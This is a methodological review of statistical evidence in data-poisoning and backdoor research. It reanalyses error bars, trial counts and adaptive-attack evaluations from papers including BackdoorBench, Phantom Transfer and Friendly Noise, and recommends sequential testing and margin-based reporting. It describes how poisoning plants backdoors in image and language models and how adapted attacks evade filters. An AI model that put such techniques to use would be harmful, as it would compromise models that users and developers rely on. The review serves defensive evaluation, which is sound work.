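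Some of the error bars are odd. In an experiment on the size of the training set, Convex Polytope has a success rate of 100.00 ± 7.07. The 7.07 comes from their rule of thumb for extreme results, which assumes a success rate of 50%. With 100 trials, that rule gives 5.00. A value of 7.07 requires 50 trials:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}=0.0707$$

The other entries confirm this. A success rate of 46.30 ± 6.79 fits 25 successes in 54 trials, and 55.10 ± 7.11 fits 27 in 49. Three of the four attacks in this experiment evidently had about 50 trials per setting, although the main text gives 100 for all experiments in that part of the paper. We can recover the counts only because the standard errors have enough decimal places. Reporting counts, such as "50 of 50", would have made this unnecessary and let readers calculate any interval they wanted.

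Schwarzschild and colleagues also calculate the standard error differently between tables. To test poisons on networks the attacker hasn't seen, they tried each poison set on two other architectures. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 8.5% of these tests, with a standard error of 1.97 percentage points. They calculated that error as if the tests were 200 independent trials, although the tests involve only 100 targets. If both architectures always gave the same result, the standard error would be 2.79 points. For the same kind of test on TinyImageNet, they calculated the standard error using 100 trials.

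The paper also reports two different values for some results. Its main benchmark table gives Convex Polytope a success rate of 33% in the white-box transfer test on CIFAR-10, while the appendix, which should contain the same results with error bars, gives 24%. For Poison Frogs, the two values are 22% and 16%. The table and the appendix may draw on separate runs of the same experiment. If so, the nine-point gap for Convex Polytope is about 1.4 standard errors, which is ordinary chance variation for 100 trials.

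With 25 trials, even large differences in success rate can be uncertain. When victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. If the trials are independent, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 13.6 points, so these results don't show which attack is stronger there. The ranking is clear on CIFAR-10, where gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 2.3%.

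### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues tested 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets, with four network architectures and five poisoning ratios, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. Covering every combination would take 15,360 evaluations, so some combinations are missing.

The evaluation settings list all of these choices but not the number of runs per combination. The total is smaller than the full grid, so it probably counts each combination once. Even so, a result could be an average over several runs.

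The evaluations also far outnumber the attacked models they require. Most defences in the collection repair a model after training, so they can all start from the same backdoored model. Training one model for each combination of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning ratio takes at most 960 runs. If one of those runs happens to produce a weak backdoor, every repair method will look good against it, and the agreement between them will be partly due to chance in that one run.

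Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to reproduce, including some whose results varied randomly even with the same settings. Repeated runs matter most for such methods, so the ones left in the benchmark are probably more stable than backdoor methods in general.

This problem is unlikely to affect broad patterns in the benchmark. For example, activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods for detecting poisoned examples, performed poorly on all four datasets, which one unlucky training run couldn't have caused.

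Results for single combinations are less reliable. One defence, anti-backdoor learning, picks out suspicious examples early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, it picked out 500 examples. None were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, but all 500 were when the attacker had poisoned 10%. Wu and colleagues explain that the model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and that this difference was larger at 10%.

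Their explanation is plausible, and they measured the difference in learning speed. But the defence might also work in some runs and fail in others at both 5% and 10%. Lelle's first sweep had a similar jump, which became a gradual rise with more seeds. A few more runs at each ratio would show whether the switch is equally sharp every time.

### Why researchers train only once

The most common reason for using few runs is the computation or money they require. Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute the small number of trials in earlier papers to attacks that take a lot of computation, and chose 25 trials for their own slowest test for the same reason. *Phantom Transfer* reports that the full set of experiments cost several thousand dollars and calls repeating every condition five times "prohibitive".

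Braun and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model add a chosen logo or symbol to an image when a trigger appears in the prompt. In some experiments, the model also adds a matching message to the text. In the data poisoning version, they altered 1% of the fine-tuning data. They answered "No" to the question about reporting suitable error bars on the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They gave several reasons, including that repeating every experiment would take a lot of compute.

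They argue that their results are stable anyway because they tested each model on 1,000 prompts. At a success rate of 50%, this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for that particular model, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

They also cite a human evaluation with 48,000 ratings. For most images, people agreed with the automatic classifier about whether the chosen symbol was visible, and the success rates based on human ratings had a correlation of 0.876 with those based on the classifier. This is good evidence that the classifier counted successes correctly. But people rated images from the same trained models, so their ratings give no evidence about what would happen in new training runs.

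Their remaining argument is that the results follow consistent trends across models and scenarios. This is the strongest of the three because each scenario uses a separately trained model. *Phantom Transfer* makes a similar argument by pooling its runs.

### Can breadth replace repetition?

Testing many combinations once each can give a precise average. For a fixed number of runs, this usually gives a more precise average than repeating a few combinations, just as testing new targets usually helps more than training extra victim models. But with only one run per combination, a surprising result for any one of them could be due to chance.

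In the image-only experiments of Braun and colleagues, 24 backdoored models had success rates from 25.6% to 86.0%, while the corresponding models without a backdoor had a success rate of 0%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for all 24 differences. The choice of symbol also had a consistent effect. Their data poisoning experiments form six groups that each tested the same three symbols, and a pear logo had the lowest success rate in every group. If the symbols were equally effective, the probability that one chosen in advance would come last in all six groups would be about 1 in 700.

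Breadth supports their comparison of trigger types less well. One type replaces the letter "o" with a Greek letter that looks identical, and the other is an ordinary English word. Braun and colleagues conclude that the look-alike letter works slightly better on both models, with an average success rate of 57.8% compared with 52.5%. But each type had the higher success rate in six of the 12 matched pairs. The average difference is 5.3 points, with a 95% t-interval from −0.5 to 11.1. Treating all 24,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.6 points and make the difference look overwhelming.

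An average over a few scenarios can also be hard to interpret. Braun and colleagues report that data poisoning against one of the models had an average success rate of 63.1% when success required both the image and the text to be wrong. That average covers three symbols, with success rates of 90.3%, 78.8% and 20.3%. The success rate for a fourth symbol could fall almost anywhere in that range or outside it.

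### What the pooled runs in Phantom Transfer show

*Phantom Transfer* tests an attack meant to make a language model favour a chosen topic, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, after fine-tuning on text written by another model, the teacher. For each of four topics, the researchers fine-tuned four student models on data from two teachers, which gives 32 attacked runs. To measure success, they put about 50 questions to each student, such as what its favourite country was, and counted how often it named the attacker's topic.

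One published evaluation reports an average success rate of 51% for 32 attacked runs and 0.25% for 32 clean runs. Its individual results produce these averages only for the 16 combinations that used data from Gemma-3, one of the teacher models. The average across all 32 attacked runs is 44%, which still supports the conclusion that the attack works.

There were probably eight clean training runs, one for each combination of student and teacher. The clean data don't depend on the topic, so one clean model can answer the questions for all four topics, and the appendix lists only one general knowledge test score per combination. Eight clean models are enough here because they almost never named the topics.

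The 96 defended runs cover six conditions with 16 runs each, one for every combination of student and topic. One condition is a control that removes 10% of the training examples at random. The others either filter examples, using word frequency or a language model judge, or have a language model paraphrase every answer. In the "oracle" versions of the filters, the defender has information that a real defender would probably lack.

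None of these defences came close to removing the attack. The lowest success rate in any of the 96 defended runs was 8%, while the highest in any clean test was 2%. The researchers tested five further defences on only one student. Only one of these came close, a classifier trained on poisoned examples, which cut success to 0% for the Stalin topic but left it between 34% and 56% for the other three. With one run per topic, we can't tell how reliable the 0% is.

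The researchers also call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal. We can test this by comparing each defended run with the control run for the same student and topic, so the large differences between topics don't affect the result.

| Defence | Average success | Change from control (points) | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 55.7% | | |
| Word frequency, basic | 51.6% | −4.1 | −9.8 to 1.6 |
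| Word frequency, oracle | 52.8% | −2.9 | −8.4 to 2.7 |
| Language model judge, basic | 53.3% | −2.4 | −7.6 to 2.8 |
| Language model judge, oracle | 47.7% | −8.0 | −12.2 to −3.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 35.9% | −19.8 | −28.1 to −11.4 |

Paraphrasing lowered success in 15 of the 16 pairs and by about a third on average. The intervals for the first three defences include zero, but they also include reductions of almost eight points or more, so these runs don't show that those defences have no effect.

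All five comparisons use the same 16 control runs, so luck in those runs affects every row. The researchers also trained the same students on the full poisoned data without any defence, which provides a check. Removing a random tenth of the examples, as the control runs did, should make little difference, so the two sets of runs are nearly repeats of each other. But average success was 50.7% without removal and 55.7% with it. For one student, OLMo-2, success on the Stalin topic was 2% without removal and 35% with it.

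The differences within these 16 pairs have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the two conditions are equivalent, a single run has a standard deviation of about nine points, including the noise from asking only 50 questions. Most of the largest differences come from OLMo-2, so this student may be unusually variable, or something else may have changed between the two sets of runs.

The oracle judge's measured effect depends on the baseline. Compared with the undefended runs, it lowered success by only 3.0 points (interval for the change, −9.5 to 3.5), while paraphrasing lowered it by 14.8 points (−25.9 to −3.6).

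These intervals treat the 16 combinations as independent, but for each topic, all four students learn from the same poisoned dataset. If we average over the students and treat each topic as one observation, the interval for paraphrasing is −38 to −2 compared with the control, and it includes zero compared with the undefended runs. Paraphrasing probably weakens the attack, but four topics are too few to estimate the size of the effect on a new topic.

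Repeating part of the study would be enough to answer that question. Fine-tuning either of the two open-weight students took about an hour on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Repeating only the control and paraphrasing conditions for both students on all four topics would therefore take about 16 GPU-hours per seed, or 64 for four more seeds, compared with several hundred for the study's original runs on open-weight models. These repeats would reduce the noise from training. Testing new topics would show how widely the result holds.

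## When does a small evaluation make a defence look proven?

A few successful attacks on a defence are much stronger evidence than a few failed ones. Suppose an attack gets past a defence in three of ten runs, and a clean model would give the attacker's label by accident in 1% of runs. Three or more accidents in ten runs would happen about once in 9,000 experiments, so ten runs are enough to show that the attack can break the defence. *Phantom Transfer* makes this kind of claim when it reports that its attack survives 11 data-level defences.

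If the attack fails in all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and a better attack might succeed more often. It is therefore much easier to show that a defence is weak with a small evaluation than to show that it is strong.

### The chance that every run fails

An attack with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing in all five independent runs, because $0.8^5\approx0.33$. The table gives this probability for other success rates and numbers of runs.

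| True success rate | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These figures assume one run on each of several randomly drawn targets. Repeating runs on a few targets can be much more misleading. Suppose the attack always succeeds on 20% of targets and never on the rest, a more extreme version of the differences that Xu and colleagues found between targets. Researchers who test three targets with eight seeds each will have 24 runs, but they will see no successful attacks 51% of the time, because that is how often all three targets will be ones on which the attack never works. With 24 different targets and one seed each, the figure would be 0.5%.

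Real attacks usually fall between these extremes. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5 and the success rates of individual targets follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), there is about an 18% chance that all 24 runs on three targets fail. Treating those runs as 24 independent failures would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 12% on the attack's success rate, while treating them as three independent failures, one per target, gives a limit of 63%.

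### Too few runs or too weak an attack

An attack can fail in every run because there were too few runs or because the attack was too weak. Let $p_{\text{tested}}$ be the true success rate of the attack that the researchers ran, and $p_{\text{best}}$ that of the best attack someone could build with the same access and budget. Then

$$p_{\text{tested}}\le p_{\text{best}}$$

More runs give a better estimate of $p_{\text{tested}}$ but don't reduce the gap between the two. If an attack ignores the defence, a thousand failed runs show only that this attack doesn't work. Weak adaptive attacks have also misled researchers. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences against manipulated test inputs, even though the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

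Running an adapted attack without the defence can show whether the adaptation has weakened the attack. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran this test for a filter that removes suspicious examples from datasets of paired images and text. The filter looks for captions that repeat the same phrases and for pairs whose image and text have unusual neighbours. To evade it, the researchers varied the wording of the poisoned captions, altered the poisoned images, or did both. They trained models with three seeds for each version of the attack, with and without the filter. The table shows some results for two attacks, BadCLIP++ and TGB.

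| Attack | Adaptation | Poison removed by the filter | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| TGB | None | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| TGB | Two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

In the third row, the filter removed almost none of the poison. The informed attacker's success rate was only about 10% because the changes that hid the poison also made it ineffective, but looking only at the last column would make the filter seem responsible. The second row is much better evidence for the defence, since the filter removed all the poison even though the attack kept its full strength.

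The third row might also support the defence if hiding the poison always weakens the attack. Li and colleagues consider this possible but say their results don't establish it. The last row is a counterexample, because the TGB poison evaded most of the filtering and remained effective.

### Choosing between noisy variants

Too few runs can also produce a weak attack. The designer of an adaptive attack usually tries several variants, scores each on a few runs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose there are ten variants, each with a true success rate of 20%, and the designer tests each one ten times. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a single variant succeeds at most $k$ times, the expected number of successes for the highest-scoring variant is

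$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(1-F(k)^{10}\big)\approx4.1$$

The winning variant therefore appears to succeed about 41% of the time, although it is no better than the others. In new tests, its success rate would average 20%.

Choosing the wrong variant is a bigger problem when testing a defence. Suppose one of the ten attack variants has a true success rate of 40% and the other nine have a rate of 20%. With ten runs each and ties broken at random, the designer picks the better variant only 48% of the time. The chosen variant's true success rate therefore averages about 30%, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. If the designer has discarded the better variant, more runs in the final evaluation won't correct the mistake. With 50 runs per variant, the designer would find the better one about 92% of the time, but the search would take 500 runs.

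The same effect makes a defence look better than it is when its designer chooses between versions. If ten versions of a defence all leave the attack with a true success rate of 20%, and each is tested in ten runs, the best-looking version will show an attack success rate of 3% on average. In 68% of such searches, the attack will fail in all ten runs against at least one version.

Li and colleagues tested seven adaptations of TGB, with three seeds each. With the filter, their average success rates ranged from 11.9% to 30.3%, but differences between seeds could account for the whole range. The standard deviation of the seven averages is about seven points, roughly the same as the standard error of a typical average. The 30.3% therefore probably overstates the strength of the top adaptation, and the average for all seven, 20.4%, is a safer figure. It is still far above the 1.6% for the original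 attack.

The final score should come from runs that were not used to choose the variant. Those runs need new seeds because the variant may have scored well through lucky training runs. They also need new targets because the variant may have scored well by suiting the few targets used in the search.

### A rise too small to detect

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proposed a defence that adds two kinds of noise to every training image. One is a fixed pattern that changes the image as much as possible without changing the model's prediction, and the other is random and changes throughout training. Poisoned images depend on small, precise pixel changes, so noise can make them ineffective.

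They argue that adapting to this defence would take too much computation, because random noise that takes one of two values at each of $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible patterns. But an attacker can sample some of these patterns while crafting the poisons instead of considering them all, as attacks already do to cope with random cropping and flipping.

To test their claim, Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent to the defence in two ways. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack whose trigger doesn't appear in the poisoned training images. One adapted version sampled random noise during crafting, and the other also used fixed noise from earlier runs of the defence. They made 24 poisoned datasets for each version, trained one victim model per dataset and tested each victim on 1,000 triggered images.

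| Version of the attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.48% ± 7.58 | 21.52% ± 8.39 |
| Random noise | 80.25% ± 8.13 | 31.05% ± 9.45 |
| Random and fixed noise | 79.08% ± 8.30 | 30.50% ± 9.40 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attacks "cannot succeed" because the success rates are within a standard deviation of one another. However, the values after the "±" are standard errors. For the original attack with the defence, $\sqrt{0.2152\times0.7848/24}$ gives exactly the reported 8.39 points. The claim also isn't quite true, since the rise from 21.52% to 31.05% is 9.53 points, slightly more than either error.

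Two measured success rates can be within one standard error of each other even when the true rates differ substantially. With the published errors, the 9.5-point rise has a standard error of 12.6 points and a 95% interval from −15 to 34. The results are therefore compatible both with an adapted attack that does no better than the original and with one that succeeds more than twice as often.

This experiment could reliably have detected only a large rise in the attack's success. According to the formulas for comparing two success rates, the adapted attack would have needed a measured success rate of about 48%, 27 points above the original's, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the adaptation had raised the true success rate to about 60%, nearly triple the original's, an experiment of this size would have missed the difference one time in five.

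This calculation may be too pessimistic. The published standard errors are calculated as if each dataset were a single success or failure, but each victim's result was a percentage over 1,000 images. For an average of percentages, this formula gives about the largest standard error possible. Another defence in the same paper has a success rate of 23.93% with an error of 3.48 points, where the formula would give 8.71. If the errors here were also about 3.5 points, the experiment could have detected a rise of about 14 points with 80% power, and the observed rise of 9.5 points would be just short of significance. The results for individual datasets would show the actual errors, and would allow a paired comparison if all versions used the same targets.

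The defence clearly helps against the adapted attacks. Without it, they still succeeded about 80% of the time, so adapting them hadn't made them ineffective. The defence lowered the success rate of the random-noise version by 49 percentage points, nearly four standard errors. However, the experiment doesn't show that adapting an attack to the defence is useless.

### No successes in 20 trials

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues defended models by imitating poisoning during training. For each batch, the defence creates poisons aimed at some of the images, then trains the model to give every image its original label. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to real poison.

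Geiping and colleagues considered two ways for an attacker to adapt. In the first, the attacker trains their own model with the same defence and crafts the poisons on it. In the second, the attacker also runs the defence's procedure while crafting. This extra step made the attack weaker because of gradient masking, where the gradients no longer point towards useful pixel changes. They judged the first to be the best option, but give no figures for the second. If they had tried only the second, even a very large evaluation would have tested a needlessly weak attack.

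A similar approach did help against another defence, ordinary adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to increase its errors. Geiping and colleagues report that attackers could overcome this defence by adding such alterations while crafting the poison, provided the defence used smaller pixel changes than the attacker. It is therefore hard to know in advance which adaptation will work, so a serious evaluation has to try several.

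Liu and colleagues tested gradient matching against their own defence, with victims trained from scratch. The attack succeeded in none of 20 trials, compared with a 90% success rate without the defence. They report this as 0.00% ± 5.59 and call the error a worst-case estimate. The standard error is largest when the success rate is 50%, and for 20 trials it is then $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or 11.18 percentage points. Dividing 0.25 by $\sqrt{20}$, without first taking the square root of 0.25, gives 5.59. They make the same mistake for the other success rates in that table. For example, they report 5% ± 1.06, where the standard error should be 4.87.

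With 0 successes in 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is 13.9%. The defence therefore greatly reduced this attack's success rate, but the result doesn't show that fewer than one in ten attacks would get through.

Some of the other results are less certain. The MetaPoison test used ready-made poisoned datasets, so the attack couldn't adapt to the defence. The reported success rate for Bullseye Polytope on a fine-tuned model is 8.33% ± 7.98, which fits one success in 12 trials and gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.2% to 38%. According to the paper, all its experiments use the same 20 fixed trials. If those trials happened to include unusually hard targets, most of the results would be too favourable to the defence.

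Computation probably limited the number of trials. Training from scratch took about eight hours per trial, or about 7 days for all 20. On one graphics processor, it would take about 20 days to run the 59 trials, all failures, needed to show a success rate below 5%, and about 100 days to run the 299 needed for 1%.

### A precise result for an unadapted attack

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used many more trials. Its defence, EPIC, repeatedly drops training images whose gradients are unlike those of other images in their class. The idea is that only some poisoned images make the attack work (about 8% in one example of training from scratch) and that these become isolated during training.

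On 100 datasets poisoned with gradient matching, EPIC reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to one. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one success in 100 is 0.03% to 5.4%, much narrower than the interval for 0 of 20. However, the attack's creators had made these datasets and hadn't designed the poisons to overcome EPIC.

Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence. To evade it, the attacker would need to give the effective poisons similar gradients throughout training, so that they formed a group and no longer looked isolated. Yang and colleagues say that this would make crafting "prohibitive" and might weaken the attack. They also suggest that an attacker could choose the images to poison more carefully, but leave this for future work. They didn't run an adaptive attack, so their 100 trials estimate $p_{\text{tested}}$ precisely but leave $p_{\text{best}}$ unknown.

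Some experiments also included repeated training runs, with a reported spread. One setting has a success rate of 1.0% ± 0.0%. The ± 0.0% is the spread across repeated runs on the same 100 datasets, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from drawing new targets. With one success in 100 trials, that uncertainty alone gives a standard error of about one percentage point.

### What later tests found

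EPIC has performed less well in later evaluations, even against standard attacks. *PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compares its own defence with EPIC and Friendly Noise on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | EPIC | Friendly Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| Narcissus (backdoor) | 43.95% | 27.31% | 8.32% |
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 46% | 42% | 8% |

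EPIC barely reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope here, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported a reduction from 80% to 0% in their own fine-tuning experiment with 20 datasets. If the attack's true success rate in that experiment had been 42%, the chance of 20 failed attacks in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. The difference must come from the training setup, the poisons or the implementation of the defence. Some caution is needed with the table, though, because the paper cites unrelated work for EPIC and Friendly Noise.

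The Narcissus result for Friendly Noise has a standard deviation of 22.3 points around its average of 8.32%. These numbers would fit a defence that works completely in 88% of runs but lets the trigger work on about 68% of images in the other 12%. A three-run evaluation would then have a 68% chance of including no successful attacks. Reporting only the average would hide these occasional severe failures.

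No well-known attack seems to target any of the three defences specifically. This is weak evidence that they work, since it may only mean that few people have tried to defeat them.

Some newer papers try more than one adaptation. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a data filter and a check on the trained model as defences for models that summarise text. In one test, the attacker spread the poison evenly between examples with high and low influence on the model. The filter then found 73.8% of the poison instead of 90.4%. The model check still detected every poisoned model, with a score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5.

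The results cover nine models and six datasets. If every combination gave one independent test, detecting all 54 would put the 95% upper limit on the share of missed models at 5.4%. That limit applies to the adaptations in the paper. The margin between 8.1 and 7.5 is small, so attacks designed to lower the score directly would be a useful next test.

### Cost and consistency

Defenders can reply that real attackers also have limited resources. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) makes this argument for poisoned documents that a language model looks up instead of training on. Adaptive attacks on its filter succeeded 22.08% of the time on average and 35% at most, but took a long time to run. A defence that slows attacks down is useful even if someone with enough computing power could break it.

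Evaluating an attack can take far more computing time than carrying it out. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker needs about four hours to train a defended model and five minutes to craft the poisons. The researchers needed 160 hours because they had to repeat the whole process 20 times, including the final training run that the victim would normally do. An evaluation can therefore require more computing time than a university group has, even when a single attack requires little.

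The computing time an attack needs can also fall quickly. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that crafting ten poisons took seven minutes, compared with 603 minutes for the older Convex Polytope attack. A claim that an attack needs too much computing should therefore state how much computing power it assumes the attacker has, so that readers can reconsider the claim when a faster method appears.

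Defenders can also point to the same result in different settings. No attack succeeded against the strongest version of the defence by Geiping and colleagues in their own 20 trials, in 100 trials by Yang and colleagues, or in 20 by Liu and colleagues. If all 140 trials were independent and had the same success rate, the 95% upper limit would be 2.1%. However, the two later groups apparently used standard poisons, so only the original 20 trials tested an attack adapted to the defence, and the limit for that attack remains 13.9%.

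Testing a defence against different kinds of attack is more useful than repeating one kind. Geiping and colleagues trained models against random noise patches and then tested two backdoor triggers. The defence reduced the success rate of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 69.89% to 29.77%, but that of a small Firefox logo only from 79.68% to 66.06%. More runs with the checkerboard wouldn't have revealed this weakness. Consistent failure by attacks is most convincing when they work in different ways and are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

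### How to report that an attack failed

A useful report of a failed attack starts with the counts and an upper confidence limit. Readers learn much more from "0 of 20, with an upper limit of 13.9%" than from "0%". If some runs share a target, the report should also give the number of targets, and the limit should account for the sharing.

The report should also give the smallest effect that the experiment had a good chance of detecting. When researchers are looking for any success at all, the success rate that would produce at least one success in $n$ independent runs with 80% probability is

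$$p=1-0.2^{1/n}$$

When an attack never succeeds in testing, researchers should report the success rate that would have given them an 80% chance of seeing at least one success. This is 27.5% for five runs, 14.9% for ten and 7.7% for 20. When comparing an adapted attack with the original, they should instead report the smallest rise they could have detected. For Friendly Noise, this would have been about 39 percentage points, given the published errors. Calculating this before the experiment helps researchers decide whether it's worth running.

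Finally, the report has to show that the adapted attack still works without the defence. Liu et al. and Li et al. both include this test. It rules out the possibility that the adaptation broke the attack, but it doesn't show that the adaptation was a good one. Researchers can check this further by running the adapted attack against a weakened version of the defence. If the adaptation doesn't help even there, its failure against the full defence is little evidence that the defence works.

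For example, researchers might report that an adapted attack succeeded on none of 60 new targets, with one victim run each, and that the same poisons succeeded on 48 of the 60 without the defence. The upper limit on the attack's success rate against the defence would be 4.9%, and if the true rate were 2.6%, there would have been an 80% chance of seeing at least one success. The researchers would also report how many variants they tried, how much computation they used and that they chose the final variant using different targets.

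## Which methods give the same confidence with fewer runs?

Planned early stopping can roughly halve the runs needed to tell a weak defence from a strong one. Testing the same cases with and without a defence saves up to two fifths of the runs in the example below. Recording how close each attack came to succeeding requires no extra runs and can help as much as doing 50% more runs. Using smaller models, or combining several experiments in one training run, can save far more, but researchers must then check the results against ordinary victim runs.

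### Stopping early by a fixed rule

Suppose researchers only want to know whether an attack gets past a defence about 5% or 30% of the time. With a fixed number of runs, they need 24 to keep the probability of mistaking either rate for the other below 5%, and they conclude that the rate is about 30% if the attack succeeds in at least four runs. With the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they assess the evidence after every run and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

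After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely those results are at 30% than at 5%:

$$\Lambda=s\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05}+f\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95}\approx1.79\,s-0.31\,f$$

For error probabilities of 5%, researchers stop and conclude that the success rate is 30% when $\Lambda$ reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$, or 5% when it falls to −2.94. In practice, they can use a table.

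| Successes so far | Conclude 30% if they came within | Conclude 5% after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10 runs |
| 1 | | 17 runs |
| 2 | 4 runs | 24 runs |
| 3 | 10 runs | 31 runs |
| 4 | 17 runs | 38 runs |

The expected number of runs is the average final value of $\Lambda$ divided by its average change per run. If the true rate is 5%, $\Lambda$ ends at −2.65 on average and falls by an average of 0.20 per run, so the test takes about 13 runs on average. If the true rate is 30%, $\Lambda$ rises by an average of 0.32 per run and the test takes about 8. These figures assume that $\Lambda$ stops exactly on a boundary, but it usually overshoots. An exact calculation gives averages of 14.4 and 10.2 runs, with error probabilities of 2.9% and 4.5%, close to those of the 24-run design.

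If each victim run takes eight hours, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, 14 runs take under five days on one graphics processor and 24 take eight days. A group with 24 processors would finish sooner by training all the victims at once. The test assumes that each run uses a new, randomly drawn case. It needs more than 24 runs in about 6% of experiments, and if the true rate is near 15%, it is almost equally likely to reach either conclusion.

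Wald's test is also a poor way to estimate a success rate. If an experiment stops after two successes in two runs, the observed rate is 100%, but the true rate could be much lower. Researchers who need an estimate should fix the number of runs in advance or use a confidence interval designed for sequential data.

Unplanned stopping makes false positives more likely, because ordinary tests allow for only one look at the data. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and researchers run a test at the 5% level after each batch of runs, stopping if the difference is significant. They will report a false difference about 14% of the time with five equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten, because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a significant result. Wald's boundaries allow for repeated checks. If the true rate is 5%, the probability that $\Lambda$ ever reaches 2.94 is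 at most 1 in 19, however often the researchers look.

### The same cases with and without the defence

To measure how much a defence helps, researchers can train one victim with the defence and one without it on each case, then apply McNemar's test, as in the earlier comparison of 45% and 55%. If the attack works only without the defence on $b$ cases and only with it on $c$ cases, the two-sided p-value is

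$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

(capped at 1). For example, suppose the attack succeeds on 22 of 40 cases without the defence and on 10 with it, and that $b=14$ and $c=2$. The p-value is 0.004. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives about 0.01.

Pairing saves more runs when the paired outcomes are more strongly correlated, and none when they are uncorrelated. To detect a drop from 50% to 20% with 80% power, researchers need about 39 separate cases per condition without pairing, or 78 victim runs. With pairing and a correlation of 0.3, they need about 31 cases and 62 runs. The correlation here can be at most 0.5, which happens when the attack succeeds against the defence only in cases where it also succeeds without the defence. Researchers then need 24 cases and 48 runs.

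Pairing also reduces the crafting work, because the same poisons are used with and without the defence. Reusing them is the right way to check that an attack adapted to the defence still works without it. But an attacker who faces no defence would use the original attack, so this comparison may underestimate the benefit of the defence.

Researchers can also train both victims in a pair with the same seed, but this probably helps little once the defence has changed the data. Summers and Dinneen found that making the smallest possible change to one starting weight produced about as much variation as changing every source of randomness. Filtering out even a few images changes the weights much more than that, and usually changes which images share a batch.

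Two models whose training losses rise and fall together may still disagree on a single target. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) compares a language model trained for the study with an existing open model that had the same starting weights and almost the same training batches. Even after 70% of training, the two models' losses rose and fell together from batch to batch. But some batches of text are harder to predict than others for any model, so this pattern could appear even if the weights had diverged.

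The two runs in a pair can share a seed as long as different pairs use different seeds. If the whole experiment used one seed, all the results would depend on the same starting weights. Researchers shouldn't expect shared seeds to reduce the number of runs needed unless a pilot shows that the two runs in a pair agree more often when they share a seed than when they don't.

### Margins instead of yes or no

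An attack that nearly succeeded and one that had no effect both count as failures. To keep the difference, researchers can record the target's margin, which is the network's score for the attacker's label minus its highest score for any other label:

$$M=z_{\text{adv}}-\max_{k\neq\text{adv}}z_k$$

The attack succeeds when the margin $M$ is positive. If margins follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the success rate is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Estimating $m$ and $s$ and putting them into this formula gives a more precise estimate of the success rate than counting successes.

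| True success rate | Yes-or-no runs needed to match one run with a margin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3.8 |

Using margins saves the most runs when successes are rare, but that is also when the estimate relies most on the margins following a bell curve. At a success rate of 1%, the estimate depends on the far tail of the distribution, and a few dozen runs provide almost no evidence of whether the curve fits there. If a backdoor works fully in some runs and not at all in others, the results form two clusters, and a single bell curve can badly misstate how often the backdoor works. Margins are therefore safer for comparing versions of an attack than for claiming that a defence almost never fails.

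The average margin can change without the success rate changing. A defence might lower margins from 8 to 3 without stopping any attacks. Some defences also make a network less confident about every image, which shrinks all its margins and makes an attack look weaker without changing any label. Margins from models trained in different ways therefore aren't on the same scale.

The loss on the correct label can be misleading too, because it rises when the network predicts any wrong label, and the attacker may need a particular one. Researchers should report the yes-or-no success rate alongside any graded measure.

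### Spreading targets across levels of difficulty

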